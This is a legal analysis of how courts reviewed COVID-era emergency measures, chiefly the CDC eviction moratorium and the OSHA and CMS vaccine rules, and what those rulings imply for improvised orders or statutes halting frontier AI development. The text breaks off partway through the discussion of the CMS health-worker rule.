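# COVID-era court rulings against stretched emergency powers, and what they mean for laws to halt AI development

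## Where emergency powers come from and how courts review them

Emergency powers let a president, governor or agency act faster, or go further, than ordinary law permits while a crisis lasts. During the COVID-19 pandemic, American officials used them to close businesses, cap attendance at worship, stop landlords from evicting tenants, require vaccination and try to cancel student debt. Between 2020 and 2023, state and federal courts struck down or suspended several of the largest of these measures. The judges mostly accepted that the emergency was real. They usually objected that officials had read an old or general statute as granting more power than it did, though in Michigan the objection was that the statute itself granted too much.

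The same rulings bear on AI halts, which are binding government orders to stop or restrict the training, deployment or internal use of an AI model. The most likely targets are frontier models, the most capable of their time, which bills often define by the computing power used to train them. A government might issue an improvised order, based on a statute written for some other kind of measure, or it might act under a halt statute, a law passed in advance that names the power and sets its conditions. In June 2026 the Commerce Department issued an improvised order against two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and bills from the same year would create an explicit halt power. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a Biden-era memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI, reviewed older laws that officials might stretch to cover AI, including the Defense Production Act of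 1950 and the export-control rules. Its short answer to whether they could support a full licensing system was "no". The COVID rulings help to show whether a halt statute would fare better in court than an improvised order, and why.

### Powers that come from statutes

The Constitution gives the president no express emergency powers. The president's emergency powers come mainly from Congress, as Goitein (2025) explains in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*. Governors similarly depend largely on the emergency acts of their state legislatures.

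Presidents have disagreed about where their powers come from. Theodore Roosevelt held that he could do anything the nation needed unless the Constitution or the laws forbade it. His successor, William Howard Taft, held that a president has only the powers he can trace to a specific grant. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* (2019) places most later presidents somewhere between the two. The Supreme Court has stayed closer to Taft's view. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), it ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without legal authority, even though the government believed the seizure "was necessary to avert a national catastrophe". The Court cited that passage in *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2021), which ended the national ban on evictions. Whether a president has any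 unwritten emergency power remains unsettled, but Goitein notes that Congress may restrict whatever power he has, so long as it acts within its own powers.

Some statutory powers are available at all times, while others take effect only when the president declares a national emergency. President Wilson issued the first national emergency proclamation in 1917, and for decades afterwards a single proclamation could activate every emergency provision. A Senate committee counted about 470 of these provisions in 1973. Three years later Congress passed the National Emergencies Act, which requires the president to formally declare an emergency and name the statutes he intends to use. The Department of Justice (2016) noted in an opinion on the Act that the president must also report to Congress what the government spends under the declaration.

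A declaration therefore activates only the powers that a statute attaches to it. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, counts 137 of these powers, plus 13 more if Congress makes the declaration itself. None of the 137 concerns the police force of Washington, D.C., which federal law lets the president control for 30 days unless Congress extends the period. As that deadline approached in 2025, President Trump said he would declare a national emergency to keep control. According to Goitein, who works at the Brennan Center, the declaration would not have let him do so.

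Each power also has a trigger, the facts or finding that the statute requires before an official may use it. Some triggers are much stricter than others. The National Emergencies Act gives the president broad discretion over when to declare an emergency. The Alien Enemies Act of 1798 needs no emergency declaration, but it applies only in a declared war or when a foreign nation or government invades or attempts a "predatory incursion". The public-health statute behind the eviction ban required little more than an official's judgment that a measure was "necessary". Declaring an emergency does not suspend the Constitution. The Congressional Research Service names only one exception, the clause on habeas corpus (a prisoner's right to have a judge review his detention), and adds that courts can review disputes over emergency powers like any others.

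### Four kinds of challenge

In a hypothetical case, people living near a paint factory fall ill, and the mayor orders the factory closed for ninety days. She acts under a 1950 city ordinance that lets her "remove refuse, disinfect buildings and take other measures necessary for health". If the owner sues, a court may have to decide whether those "other measures" include closing a factory.

His obvious argument is that the ordinance does not authorize the closure. A judge who reads "other measures" alongside the ordinance's references to refuse and disinfectant may well conclude that the phrase covers cleaning but not a three-month closure. The judge would then strike down the order, however dangerous the fumes are. But the city council can easily fix the problem by passing a clearer ordinance the following week.

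This argument takes a stronger form, the major questions doctrine, against the largest federal measures. An agency or president who claims a power of vast economic or political significance must show clear authorization from Congress. In the eviction ruling, the Supreme Court wrote that it expects Congress "to speak clearly" when it grants such a power. Ambiguous wording that might support a modest measure will therefore not support an enormous one. The justices developed the doctrine over several decades.

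If the council had instead written, "The mayor may close any business whenever she sees fit," the closure would fit the text, and the owner would have to argue that the ordinance grants too much power. That argument relies on the nondelegation doctrine, the constitutional rule that a legislature may not hand its lawmaking power to the executive without adequate limits. A federal statute satisfies the doctrine by supplying an intelligible principle, which is guidance definite enough for a court to tell whether the executive has followed it. State courts apply their own versions under their own constitutions, as Michigan's did in 2020. Broad wording in an emergency law makes it easier to show that the law covers an order, but harder to defend the law as a lawful grant of power.

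If the council drafts the ordinance more carefully, it might let the mayor close a factory for up to ninety days when the city's health officer finds in writing that its emissions are making people ill. With such a finding, both arguments against the closure fail. But if the owner can prove that the mayor picked his factory because he campaigned against her, and that she left an identical one open across the road, he can claim that the order violates an individual right, in this case free speech. Rewriting the ordinance would not defeat that claim. How strictly courts review a claim of this kind depends on the restriction. An ordinary business restriction needs only a rational connection to a legitimate purpose, but one that singles out religious worship must pass strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and a measure narrowly tailored to serve it. Much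 of the litigation over closed churches and synagogues concerned which of these standards applied.

Finally, the owner may concede that the order is lawful and ask for money. The Constitution requires just compensation for a taking, which occurs when the government appropriates or severely restricts private property. If he wins, the factory stays shut and the city pays him. Many businesses tried this after the COVID closures, and few succeeded.

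A legislature can explicitly grant a power that is missing and add limits to a grant that is too broad, but it cannot remove a constitutional right or the duty to compensate by statute. A statute that explicitly authorizes a halt to AI development should help most against the objection that the government lacks the power, which defeated most of the federal COVID measures. It would do little against a developer's claims about rights or compensation, and the court would also review whether the government stayed within the statute's own limits. Judges generally prefer to decide a case on statutory rather than constitutional grounds if they can, because the legislature can then respond by changing the law.

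### Who decides what a statute means

A court defers when it accepts an official's judgment on law or fact instead of reaching its own. For forty years, federal courts gave agencies a strong form of deference on questions of law under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), a dispute over the term "stationary source" in the Clean Air Act. If Congress had directly addressed the precise question, the judge followed Congress's answer. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the judge had to accept any "permissible" reading the agency offered, even one the judge would not have reached alone, which gave an advantage to officials relying on vague old statutes.

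The Supreme Court ended that head start on 28 June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, a case about a National Marine Fisheries Service rule. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for six justices, relied on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which directs courts to decide "all relevant questions of law". Judges must now find the best reading of a statute themselves. They may still give weight to an agency's view, especially if the agency has reasoned thoroughly and held the view consistently over time, but that view does not bind them. An improvised order will tend to lack that consistency because it uses an old statute in a new way.

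*Loper Bright* left in place judicial deference to agencies on facts and policy. Where Congress has expressly given an agency discretion, the court decides the limits of that discretion and then checks that the agency reasoned sensibly within them. In *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), on vaccination of health workers, the Supreme Court majority described this check as ensuring that the agency stayed "within a zone of reasonableness". If Congress authorized a named official to halt training on finding that a model posed a specified danger, judges would interpret the word "danger" themselves but would probably give the finding some deference. They would not defer to an official's argument that an export law covers the model.

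The Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright*, which overruled *Chevron*, in 2024, after all of the COVID rulings, so it did not shape them. *Chevron* also did little for the government in the COVID cases that reached the Supreme Court, which by its own account had not deferred to an agency under *Chevron* since 2016. Overruling *Chevron* probably matters more in the lower courts, which had to contend with the old test until 2024 and would be the first to hear a challenge to an AI halt.

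### Rulings made before the case is over

A lawsuit over an emergency order can take years, while the order may last only months, so the parties fight hardest over whether the order applies in the meantime. A stay is a court order that suspends a measure or judgment while the case continues. In *Nken v. Holder* (2009), a deportation case, the Supreme Court distinguished a stay from an injunction, which tells a person what to do or not to do. A stay temporarily removes the legal force of the order or judgment on which someone would otherwise act.

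A stay can help either the government or its challengers. On 13 January 2022 the Supreme Court stayed a federal rule that required vaccination or testing at large employers, which blocked the rule. The same day it stayed two lower-court injunctions against the vaccine rule for health workers, which let that rule go ahead. In the eviction case, a district court held the ban unlawful but stayed its own judgment, which kept the ban in force until the Supreme Court lifted the stay.

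A court weighing a stay asks whether the applicant has made a strong showing that he is likely to succeed on the merits (the legal substance of the case), whether he will suffer irreparable injury without a stay, whether a stay would substantially injure the other parties, and where the public interest lies. Under *Nken*, the first two factors matter most, and a "better than negligible" chance of winning is not enough. When the government is the opposing party, the court treats the government's interests and the public interest as one factor.

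The phrase "likely to succeed" recurs in the COVID rulings because the justices were predicting a final judgment, with varying confidence. According to Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Stays OSHA Vaccination and Testing Standard* (2022), the Court found the challengers to the workplace rule "likely to succeed" on their claim that the agency lacked statutory authority. In the eviction case, the Court called the challengers "virtually certain to succeed", which leaves little room for a different result later. Justice Breyer objected in dissent that the Court was acting "without full briefing or argument"; the majority replied that the parties had briefed the case thoroughly, twice. The Court did hear oral argument in the two vaccine cases, six days before deciding them.

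A government victory at this stage calls for more caution. SCOTUSblog's *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* records that the Court left the eviction ban in place on 29 June 2021, although four justices would have ended it. A fifth, Justice Kavanaugh, also thought the ban unlawful but was willing to let it run for its last few weeks. A measure can therefore survive a stay application even when most of the justices doubt its legality. Outsiders often cannot tell when this has happened, because the Court rarely explains its emergency rulings, as the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) points out. The eviction ruling of August 2021 and the two vaccine rulings are useful guides partly because the majority did explain its reasoning.

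A developer facing an AI halt would probably ask a court for interim relief within days. The judge's first reading of the statute might decide the case in practice, because a frontier model can lose much of its commercial value before an appeal ends.

### The main rulings

Compensation claims went through the lower courts one at a time. The leading rulings on the other kinds of challenge, with the 2026 tariff decision that followed them, are these:

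| Date | Case and measure | Vote | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2020 | *Wisconsin Legislature v. Palm* (Wisconsin Supreme Court): stay-at-home order | 4–3 | Struck down |
| 29 May 2020 | *South Bay United Pentecostal Church v. Newsom*: California's limits on worship | 5–4 | Left in force |
| 2 October 2020 | *In re Certified Questions* (Michigan Supreme Court): governor's orders under a 1945 emergency act | 4–3 | Act held unconstitutional |
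| 25 November 2020 | *Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn v. Cuomo*: New York's limits on worship | 5–4 | Blocked while the case continued |
| 31 March 2021 | *Fabick v. Evers* (Wisconsin Supreme Court): repeated emergency declarations | 4–3 | Struck down |
| 29 June 2021 | *Alabama Association of Realtors*, first application: national eviction ban | Four justices would have ended it | Left in force |
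| 26 August 2021 | *Alabama Association of Realtors*, second application: renewed eviction ban | 6–3 | Ended |
| 13 January 2022 | *National Federation of Independent Business v. OSHA*: vaccine-or-test rule for large employers | 6–3 | Stayed |
| 13 January 2022 | *Biden v. Missouri*: vaccine rule for health workers | 5–4 | Allowed to take effect |
| 30 June 2023 | *Biden v. Nebraska*: student debt cancellation | 6–3 | Struck down |
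| 20 February 2026 | *Learning Resources v. Trump*: tariffs under an emergency statute | 6–3 | Struck down |

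## The national eviction moratorium

Congress itself imposed the first national limit on evictions in March 2020. For 120 days, the CARES Act, a pandemic relief law, barred landlords from filing to evict tenants, but only at properties that took part in federal assistance programs or had federally backed loans. Federally backed financing covered about 12.3 million rental units, home to 28% of renters. The limit lapsed on 24 July 2020, and Congress did not renew it.

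Six weeks later the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public-health agency, imposed a much broader one. The CDC's *Temporary Halt in Residential Evictions To Prevent the Further Spread of COVID-19* (2020) covered rented homes across the country, except in American Samoa and in places whose own bans protected tenants at least as well. To qualify, tenants had to declare under penalty of perjury that they met an income test, had lost income or faced large medical bills, had sought government help, were paying what they could, and would probably end up homeless or in crowded housing if evicted. They still owed the rent, and landlords could still evict them for reasons other than nonpayment, such as damaging the property.

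The order was due to expire at the end of 2020. Congress extended it by one month, to 31 January 2021, and provided $25 billion in rental aid. The CDC then extended the order three times on its own authority, to the end of March, then June, then July.

Realtor associations and property managers in Alabama and Georgia sued, and on 5 May 2021 a federal district court in Washington held that the CDC lacked the power to impose the moratorium. Nine days later the court stayed its own judgment. The judge reasoned that the government had not shown a substantial likelihood of winning but had raised a "serious legal question". The appeals court for the District of Columbia left the stay in place, and on 29 June the Supreme Court did the same by a 5–4 vote. Justice Kavanaugh cast the deciding vote to leave the ban in force until it expired on 31 July, adding that the remaining weeks would let officials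 distribute more of the rental aid. But he warned that any further extension would need "clear and specific congressional authorization (via new legislation)".

No other justice joined that opinion, so it was not a ruling of the Court, but the administration at first treated it as one. Two days before the ban expired, the White House asked Congress to extend it and said it could not act itself, as Wiersema reported for *Good Morning America*. At a briefing on 2 August, an official told reporters that the CDC's director and her team had found no legal authority even for a ban limited to counties with high infection rates (White House, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki*, 2021). The CDC issued such a ban the next day.

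President Biden had pushed the agency to look again. He admitted that most of the constitutional scholars he had consulted expected the new order to fail, according to KQED's *CDC Issues New Eviction Ban for Most of the Country*, but he thought it would probably give states and cities more time to hand out aid even if someone challenged it in court. Sherman, Gresko and Boak (2021) reported in *Doubts surround legality of new temporary eviction ban* that the administration was relying on the differences between the new order and the old one. Rev's *Press Secretary Jen Psaki White House Press Conference Transcript August 6* shows that by 6 August the White House was calling the order a proper use of lawful authority and stating, accurately, that the Supreme Court had not ruled otherwise.

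The differences were modest. The CDC's *Temporary Halt in Residential Evictions in Communities With Substantial or High Transmission* (2021) applied only in counties above a set level of infection, stopped applying to a county after 14 consecutive days below that level, and ran to 3 October. But over 80% of counties already met the threshold on 1 August, and over 90% did by the end of the month.

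The landlords returned to the district court, which agreed that the stay no longer made sense but considered itself bound by the appeals court's earlier decision. On 20 August the appeals court again refused to lift the stay. The landlords applied to the Supreme Court the same day, and on 26 August the Court lifted the stay by a vote of 6–3, nearly a year after the CDC first banned evictions.

### Two readings of section 361(a)

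The CDC's authority rested on section 361(a) of the Public Health Service Act, which Congress passed in 1944. The provision has two sentences.

The first sentence authorizes the Surgeon General, with the approval of the Secretary of Health and Human Services, to make and enforce regulations that "in his judgment are necessary" to stop communicable diseases from entering the country or spreading between states. (A later regulation passed this power to the CDC.) The second sentence allows him to carry out those regulations through inspection, fumigation, disinfection, sanitation, pest extermination, the destruction of infected or contaminated animals and articles, "and other measures, as in his judgment may be necessary".

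The government argued that the first sentence made any measure lawful if the CDC judged it necessary to control the spread of COVID-19. The Supreme Court majority replied that the second sentence shows what kinds of measure the first one covers. The measures it lists all act directly on the disease, by finding, isolating or destroying it. An eviction ban is less direct. It prevents spread between states only if a landlord would otherwise evict a tenant who would then move to another state and arrive infected. The CDC's own figures suggest that most evicted tenants would not leave their state, since only about 15% of Americans who move in a year cross a state line. The agency answered that infections within a state feed infections between states, so it had to control the first to control the second. This is sensible epidemiology, but reading the statute this way would bring nearly every local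 source of infection within the CDC's reach.

The majority also looked at how officials had used the provision since 1944. They had rarely invoked it, and never to stop an eviction. They had mostly used it to quarantine infected people or to ban the sale of animals that carry disease, such as small turtles that spread salmonella.

Justice Breyer, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Kagan, disagreed with the majority's reading. In his view, the first sentence grants the whole power, and its plain meaning includes an eviction ban if one is needed to stop a disease from spreading. He read the second sentence as adding to that power by making explicit that officials may act on private property, which a court might otherwise have doubted. He had some support from a key drafter, who told a congressional subcommittee in 1944 that the second sentence was meant to "expressly authorize" inspections and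 other steps needed to enforce a quarantine. Breyer also pointed to the words "other measures" at the end of the list, which the majority left out of its summary.

The majority did not answer the drafter's testimony, which counts against the claim that Congress wrote the second sentence as a limit. But the testimony helps the CDC less than Breyer suggested, because steps to enforce a quarantine are very different from a national ban on evictions. His historical example has a similar weakness. In 1920 a health department told landlords that they could not remove anyone with influenza or pneumonia without its permission, and Breyer cited this to show that eviction bans were a familiar tool of disease control when Congress wrote the law. But that instruction protected tenants who were already ill, so it resembles a quarantine more than a ban protecting healthy people who have lost their jobs.

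*Delegation, Property Rights and Federalism*, a commentary on the ruling from the legal blog Administrative Law Matters, finds "significant force" in Breyer's reading and concludes that the ban was at least not clearly invalid. That seems fair on the text alone. The majority probably has the better reading, but the two sentences do not make the landlords' victory as certain as the opinion claims.

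### The size of the power

In case the text was ambiguous, the majority also relied on the major questions doctrine, citing figures in support. The ban covered at least 80% of the country, including between 6 million and 17 million tenants at risk of eviction. Congress had provided nearly $50 billion in rental aid, which the majority took as a reasonable proxy for the ban's economic impact. Violators faced a fine of up to $250,000 and a year in jail.

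The $250,000 fine applied only if a violation led to someone's death, and the ordinary maximum for an individual was $100,000. The aid, more exactly about $46.5 billion, was meant to pay rent that tenants still owed under the order, so it measures the rent crisis better than the cost of the ban. Neither point changes the result, since the ban was enormous by any measure. The majority added that the landlord-tenant relationship is traditionally a matter for state law, and that Congress must use "exceedingly clear language" to shift power from the states to the federal government or to extend the government's power over private property.

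The government had identified no limit in section 361(a) except that the CDC must consider a measure necessary. The Court asked whether the CDC could then also require free grocery delivery to the homes of the sick, or make manufacturers supply free computers and telecommunications companies supply free high-speed internet so that people could work from home. It is hard to see why it couldn't on the government's reading, since each measure would keep people apart and so reduce infections, including some in other states.

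Administrative Law Matters objects that all three examples force companies to do something, while the eviction ban only told landlords not to do something. It adds that Congress itself could not impose such commands, because the Supreme Court held in *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012), the case on compulsory health insurance, that the power to regulate interstate commerce does not include the power to make people engage in it. The objection is only partly convincing, because *Sebelius* concerned people who had stayed out of a market, whereas a telecommunications company is already in one.

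The CDC's reading of the statute would also have given it very broad power through prohibitions alone. The blog's milder example is a rule barring employers from refusing to let people work from home, which would have affected a large share of the country's workplaces. The CDC could have forbidden banks to foreclose on mortgages, since a family that loses its house also moves in with relatives. Its orders expressly excluded foreclosures, but its reading of the statute didn't require that. By the same reasoning, it could have stopped employers from dismissing workers, because people who lose their wages may lose their homes.

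The CDC's reading of the statute limited its power to preventing the spread of communicable disease from abroad or between states, conditions that exclude very little during a pandemic. The August order contained tighter limits, including the hardship declaration, the infection threshold and the October end date, but the CDC had written them and could remove them. The majority was looking for limits in the statute, which is why a narrower order gained the government so little and why the opinion calls the new ban, apart from its slightly smaller area, "indistinguishable from the old".

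Breyer's best reply was that if Congress trusted the CDC with the harsher power of quarantine, there was little reason to demand clearer words for a milder one. Nobody disputed that section 361(a) lets the agency confine people, which arguably restricts them far more than an eviction ban restricts a landlord. The majority did not respond directly, but its reading implies that an eviction ban is different because it acts on the housing market rather than on the infection. In effect, the justices disagreed about whether the statute's limits depend on how severe a measure is or on how directly it attacks the disease.

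### When Congress acts and then stops

Congress had legislated on evictions twice and then stopped, and both sides cited that history. Breyer stressed that when Congress extended the ban for one month, it described the ban as an order issued under section 361 and raised no objection. The CDC went further and said that Congress had approved the order as an exercise of the agency's authority. In the majority's account, the CDC had twice filled a gap that Congress had left, first by replacing the expired CARES Act limit with a broader ban, and then by continuing the ban by itself after the one-month extension ran out.

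Congress's one-month extension is weak evidence for the government. Congress may have believed that the CDC had the power to impose the ban, or it may have doubted this and supplied the authority itself. It described the order as issued under section 361 but did not state that the CDC could renew it. In March 2021, Congress added more than $21 billion in rental aid through the American Rescue Plan but left the ban for the CDC to extend again. The agency inferred that Congress meant the aid and the ban to work together, but one could equally infer that Congress preferred rental aid to a ban.

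The majority did not treat this silence as a prohibition, and its reading of section 361(a) would stand even if Congress had never mentioned evictions. The history mattered more in deciding whether to lift the stay. The majority wrote that Congress knew a further extension would almost surely require a new law, yet did nothing in the several weeks before the ban expired. This was slightly unfair, since Congress received the White House's public request only two days before the deadline. But the earlier statutes showed that Congress could halt evictions, which undercut any suggestion that the CDC had to act because no one else could.

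### The public-health evidence and the speed of the decision

Breyer devoted much of his dissent to what would happen if evictions resumed. The Delta variant, which was more than twice as contagious as earlier variants, had pushed COVID-19 cases to about 150,000 a day. Hospitals were admitting over 12,000 patients a day.

The CDC had relied on mathematical models and a comparison of states. The models suggested that lifting eviction bans raised the risk of infection by 30% for evicted people and the households that took them in. The comparison covered 43 states and the District of Columbia and adjusted for differences in testing, school closures, stay-at-home orders and mask rules. Ten weeks after a state lifted its own ban, its infection rate was 1.6 times that of states that had kept theirs. After sixteen weeks, the ratio was 2.1 for infections and 5.4 for deaths. The researchers attributed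 over 433,000 cases and over 10,000 deaths to the lifting of state bans.

These estimates are rough. The 95% confidence interval for the ten-week infection figure runs from 1.0, which would mean no difference, to 2.3, and the data predate vaccination. The CDC also conceded that it had limited evidence on spread between states, the subject of section 361(a). Still, the research gave the agency reasonable grounds to expect that a wave of evictions would lead to deaths.

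Breyer weighed this against the landlords' losses, which were financial and which Congress had appropriated billions to cover. The majority replied that landlords had no guarantee of ever recovering the rent (some later sought compensation from the government), that many had modest means, and that officials had had three more months to distribute the aid. The aid was arriving slowly. It reached over 290,000 households in June, when about 6.9 million were behind on their rent. The majority did not dispute the danger from Delta, but it held that an agency may not act unlawfully even for a good purpose. Once it had decided that the CDC lacked authority, no amount of epidemiological evidence could have saved the ban.

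Breyer also thought the Court should not have decided the question this way. By its own standards, it should lift a lower court's stay only if that court has clearly and demonstrably erred. The federal appeals courts had split, with one in Washington siding with the government and the Sixth Circuit, which covers several Midwestern and Southern states, siding against it, so there were at least arguments on both sides. The Supreme Court docket shows that the landlords applied on a Friday, the government had until noon on Monday to respond, and the ruling came that Thursday without oral argument. Breyer had a good example of what such haste can miss. In the first round, the landlords had argued that falling case numbers and effective vaccines left no public-health reason for the ban. At that time, fewer than 20% of counties would have met the August order's threshold.

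That example is a strong argument against hurried predictions about a disease but a weaker one against this ruling, because the majority's reading of section 361(a) did not depend on whether cases were rising or falling. The district court had also written a full opinion on the provision. More time might have produced a better answer to the drafter's testimony, but probably not a different result, given the positions five justices had already taken in June.

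When a statute lets a federal agency do what it judges "necessary" but lists smaller and more direct measures as examples, the agency may not use that general power to impose a measure of vast economic and political significance. Congress must specifically authorize such a measure, even if the emergency is grave or the agency narrows its order somewhat.

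## Two vaccine mandates, one struck down and one upheld on the same day

The CDC lost the eviction case because it had used a quarantine law to make housing policy. The two vaccine rules that reached the Supreme Court a few months later had a stronger legal basis. The Labor Department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) relied on a statute about dangers to workers. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the main federal health-insurance programs for older, disabled and poor Americans, relied on statutes about patient safety. President Biden announced both rules on 9 September 2021, and the agencies published them on 5 November. On 13 January 2022, the justices voted 6–3 to suspend OSHA's rule and 5–4 to let the CMS rule take effect.

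Both were interim rulings, but OSHA gave up its rule within two weeks.

### OSHA's emergency power

OSHA usually makes safety rules slowly. It must publish a proposal, take comments and hold a hearing if someone asks for one. Szymendera (2022), in *Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA)*, cites a government audit that found 59 major standards took an average of seven years and nine months. In an emergency, the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 lets OSHA issue an emergency temporary standard, which takes effect as soon as OSHA publishes it, without comments or hearings. It also serves as the proposal for a permanent rule, which OSHA must finish within six months.

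The Secretary of Labor may use the shortcut only after determining that employees face "grave danger" from toxic or physically harmful substances or agents, or from new hazards, and that the emergency standard is "necessary" to protect them. The Act does not define grave danger.

Courts have taken both tests seriously. In November 1983 OSHA cut the permitted level of asbestos in workplace air, claiming that six months of exposure at the old limit would eventually kill 80 workers. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted that judging the gravity of a danger was OSHA's job, but found the estimate poorly supported. It also doubted that the standard was necessary, partly because OSHA already had rules on respirators. OSHA said those rules were hard to enforce, but the court replied that this hardly justified "the most dramatic weapon in OSHA's enforcement arsenal".

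OSHA did not issue another emergency standard for more than 37 years. In 2006 two unions asked for one on diacetyl, a butter flavoring that researchers had linked to a serious lung disease in workers who breathed it. According to Szymendera, OSHA later told auditors that it might have been able to show grave danger, but that necessity would have been harder to show because manufacturers were already reducing or removing the chemical.

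Before the pandemic, OSHA had used its emergency power nine times. Opponents challenged six of those standards, and courts upheld only one in full, as the majority noted in *National Federation of Independent Business v. Department of Labor* (2022), usually called *NFIB v. OSHA*. The agency's first COVID standard, in June 2021, covered only health-care employers and did not require vaccination. OSHA withdrew most of it that December because it could not finish a permanent rule in six months.

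### The rule for large employers

The November standard was far broader, covering 84.2 million workers at employers with at least 100 employees. Each employer had to require vaccination unless it chose to let unvaccinated workers take a weekly test and wear a mask, and it did not have to pay for the tests. A willful violation carried a fine of up to $136,532. The rule overrode conflicting state laws.

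OSHA exempted people who worked alone, entirely from home or entirely outdoors, and it allowed for medical and religious objections. By OSHA's own estimate, only 9% of landscapers and groundskeepers qualified for the outdoor exemption. Reason's *In the Case That Blocked OSHA's Vaccine Mandate, the Justices Disagreed* gives the example of a consultant who works mostly from home but would still have been covered because of occasional visits to the office.

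Businesses, nonprofits and 27 states challenged the rule, filing petitions in every regional federal appeals court. The Fifth Circuit suspended the rule the day after publication. A random draw then sent the cases to the Sixth Circuit, whose judges split 8–8 on whether the full court should hear them at the outset. The tie left the cases with a three-judge panel, which lifted the suspension on 17 December. Chief Judge Sutton, dissenting from the denial of full-court review, wrote that such broad power needed "unmistakable legislative support". Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *The OSHA Mandate Decision and the Sixth Circuit* traces much of the Supreme Court majority's reasoning to his dissent.

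### Hazards of work and hazards of daily life

The majority began with the major questions doctrine. Ordering 84 million people to get vaccinated or tested was clearly a matter of vast significance, so the justices asked whether the Act "plainly authorizes" the rule. They thought it did not, because the Act lets OSHA set workplace safety standards rather than "broad public health measures".

The government agreed that OSHA may regulate only work-related dangers but argued that COVID-19 was one. The majority answered that the disease is a risk in many workplaces but not an occupational hazard in most. People also catch it at home, at school and at sporting events, so it is a general risk like crime or air pollution. The majority reasoned that if OSHA could regulate any such risk because people also face it at work, its authority would extend to most of ordinary life.

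This argument rests on the agency's mission. A court reads broad statutory language in light of the job Congress created the agency to do, assuming that legislators would not have given a major decision to officials whose expertise lies elsewhere. The argument can succeed even when the wording of the power, taken alone, covers the measure.

The majority supported it with an argument from lack of precedent. In half a century OSHA had never adopted a general public-health rule of this kind, which the majority took as a "telling indication" that it had no power to do so. Justice Gorsuch, in a concurrence that Justices Thomas and Alito joined, added an awkward detail. Less than two years earlier the Department of Labor had told a federal court that the same provision did "not authorize OSHA to issue sweeping health standards" affecting workers' lives outside the workplace. (Gorsuch also thought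 that, if the provision really were as broad as OSHA now claimed, it would probably violate the nondelegation doctrine.)

The majority wrote that "targeted regulations are plainly permissible" where features of a job or workplace make COVID-19 especially dangerous, as for researchers who handle the virus and people who work in particularly crowded or cramped conditions. It faulted OSHA for treating "lifeguards and linemen" in the same way as "medics and meatpackers". A narrower rule might have survived, because OSHA's statute covers dangerous workplaces. Narrowing the eviction ban did not help the CDC, because its statute did not cover the housing market, however few counties the ban applied to.

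The challengers predicted that the rule would cost billions of dollars and cause hundreds of thousands of resignations. The government predicted that it would save over 6,500 lives and prevent about 250,000 hospitalizations in six months. The majority declined to weigh these consequences, writing that this was a task for elected officials. That is odd in a ruling on a stay, since the usual test includes harm to other parties and the public interest. But the outcome would have been the same, because here, as in the eviction case, no benefit could make up for the agency's lack of authority.

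### The dissenters' reading of the text

In a joint dissent, Justices Breyer, Sotomayor and Kagan mainly argued that OSHA had a duty to issue the rule, as well as the power. The virus is a physically harmful agent, and in 2021 it was also a new hazard. It had killed more than 725,000 Americans by the time OSHA published the rule, so the danger was grave. OSHA had gathered studies showing that vaccination, or testing with masks, would reduce infections at work more than any milder policy. Under the Act, the Secretary "shall" issue an emergency standard in these circumstances.

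They added that the text does not exclude a hazard just because people also face it outside work. OSHA regulates fire, faulty wiring, blocked exits, noise and unsafe drinking water, all of which are dangerous in homes and stadiums too. Congress had also given OSHA $100 million in March 2021 to protect workers from COVID-19, which makes little sense if the disease is not a workplace hazard.

The majority replied that a vaccine mandate is "strikingly unlike" a fire or sanitation rule, because a vaccination "cannot be undone at the end of the workday". This doesn't quite meet the objection. Whether a remedy is permanent has no bearing on whether the danger is occupational, and a worker whose employer offered the testing option could take off his mask when he went home. The majority also noted that the March 2021 law contained nothing about a vaccine mandate, which the president did not announce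 until six months later, and that the Senate had voted in December to disapprove OSHA's rule. Congress's actions don't help either side much. The law's funding shows that Congress thought OSHA had work to do on COVID-19, but not that it had this rule in mind, and a vote by one chamber does not change the law.

The dissenters also answered the fear of unlimited power better than the CDC had. They accepted that OSHA may regulate only hazards present in the workplace or, "at least", those that workplace conditions help to create. They argued that COVID-19 met even the narrower test, because colleagues share indoor air for hours and have little say over who sits next to them. OSHA may also issue an emergency standard only if there is a grave danger and the standard is necessary, and courts had thrown out standards that failed those tests. Section 361(a), the CDC's provision, had no comparable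 requirements.

The dissent probably has the better argument on the text of the Act. The majority's strongest point is that OSHA chose its 84 million workers by the size of their employer, which is a poor guide to their risk of infection. The rule covered a landscaping company with 150 employees but not a meatpacking plant with 90. The Fifth Circuit had similarly found the rule poorly tailored to the risks of different jobs. The majority could have held on that ground that OSHA had not shown the standard to be "necessary" for so many different workplaces, but it expressly left open whether the rule satisfied the two emergency tests. The dissenters would have opposed a ruling on necessity too, since OSHA had found that transmission does not vary by industry, and the Act makes such findings conclusive if substantial evidence supports them.

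### Health workers and federal money

The CMS rule rested on a different kind of authority, the power to set conditions that hospitals, nursing homes and other facilities must meet to receive payment from Medicare or Medicaid. For hospitals, Congress authorized the Secretary of Health and Human Services to add requirements that he considers "necessary in the interest of the health and safety" of patients. The statutes for most other kinds of facility use similar words.

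Using these provisions, CMS required participating facilities to have their staff vaccinated. The rule covered about 10 million workers. It allowed medical and religious exemptions and excluded staff who worked remotely full-time, but it offered no testing alternative. A facility that refused risked financial penalties, loss of payment for new patients and eventually removal from the programs. Two district courts blocked the rule, which put it on hold in roughly half the states, as Howe reported in *Fractured court blocks vaccine-or-test requirement for large workplaces but green-lights vaccine mandate*.

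The Supreme Court majority found that the rule "fits neatly" within the statute. Preventing a hospital from infecting its patients is an obvious way to protect their health and safety. In many facilities at least 35% of staff were unvaccinated. CMS had evidence that the virus spreads from staff to patients, and Medicare and Medicaid patients are often old or already ill. CMS had also found that some patients were avoiding necessary treatment for fear of catching the virus from unvaccinated staff.

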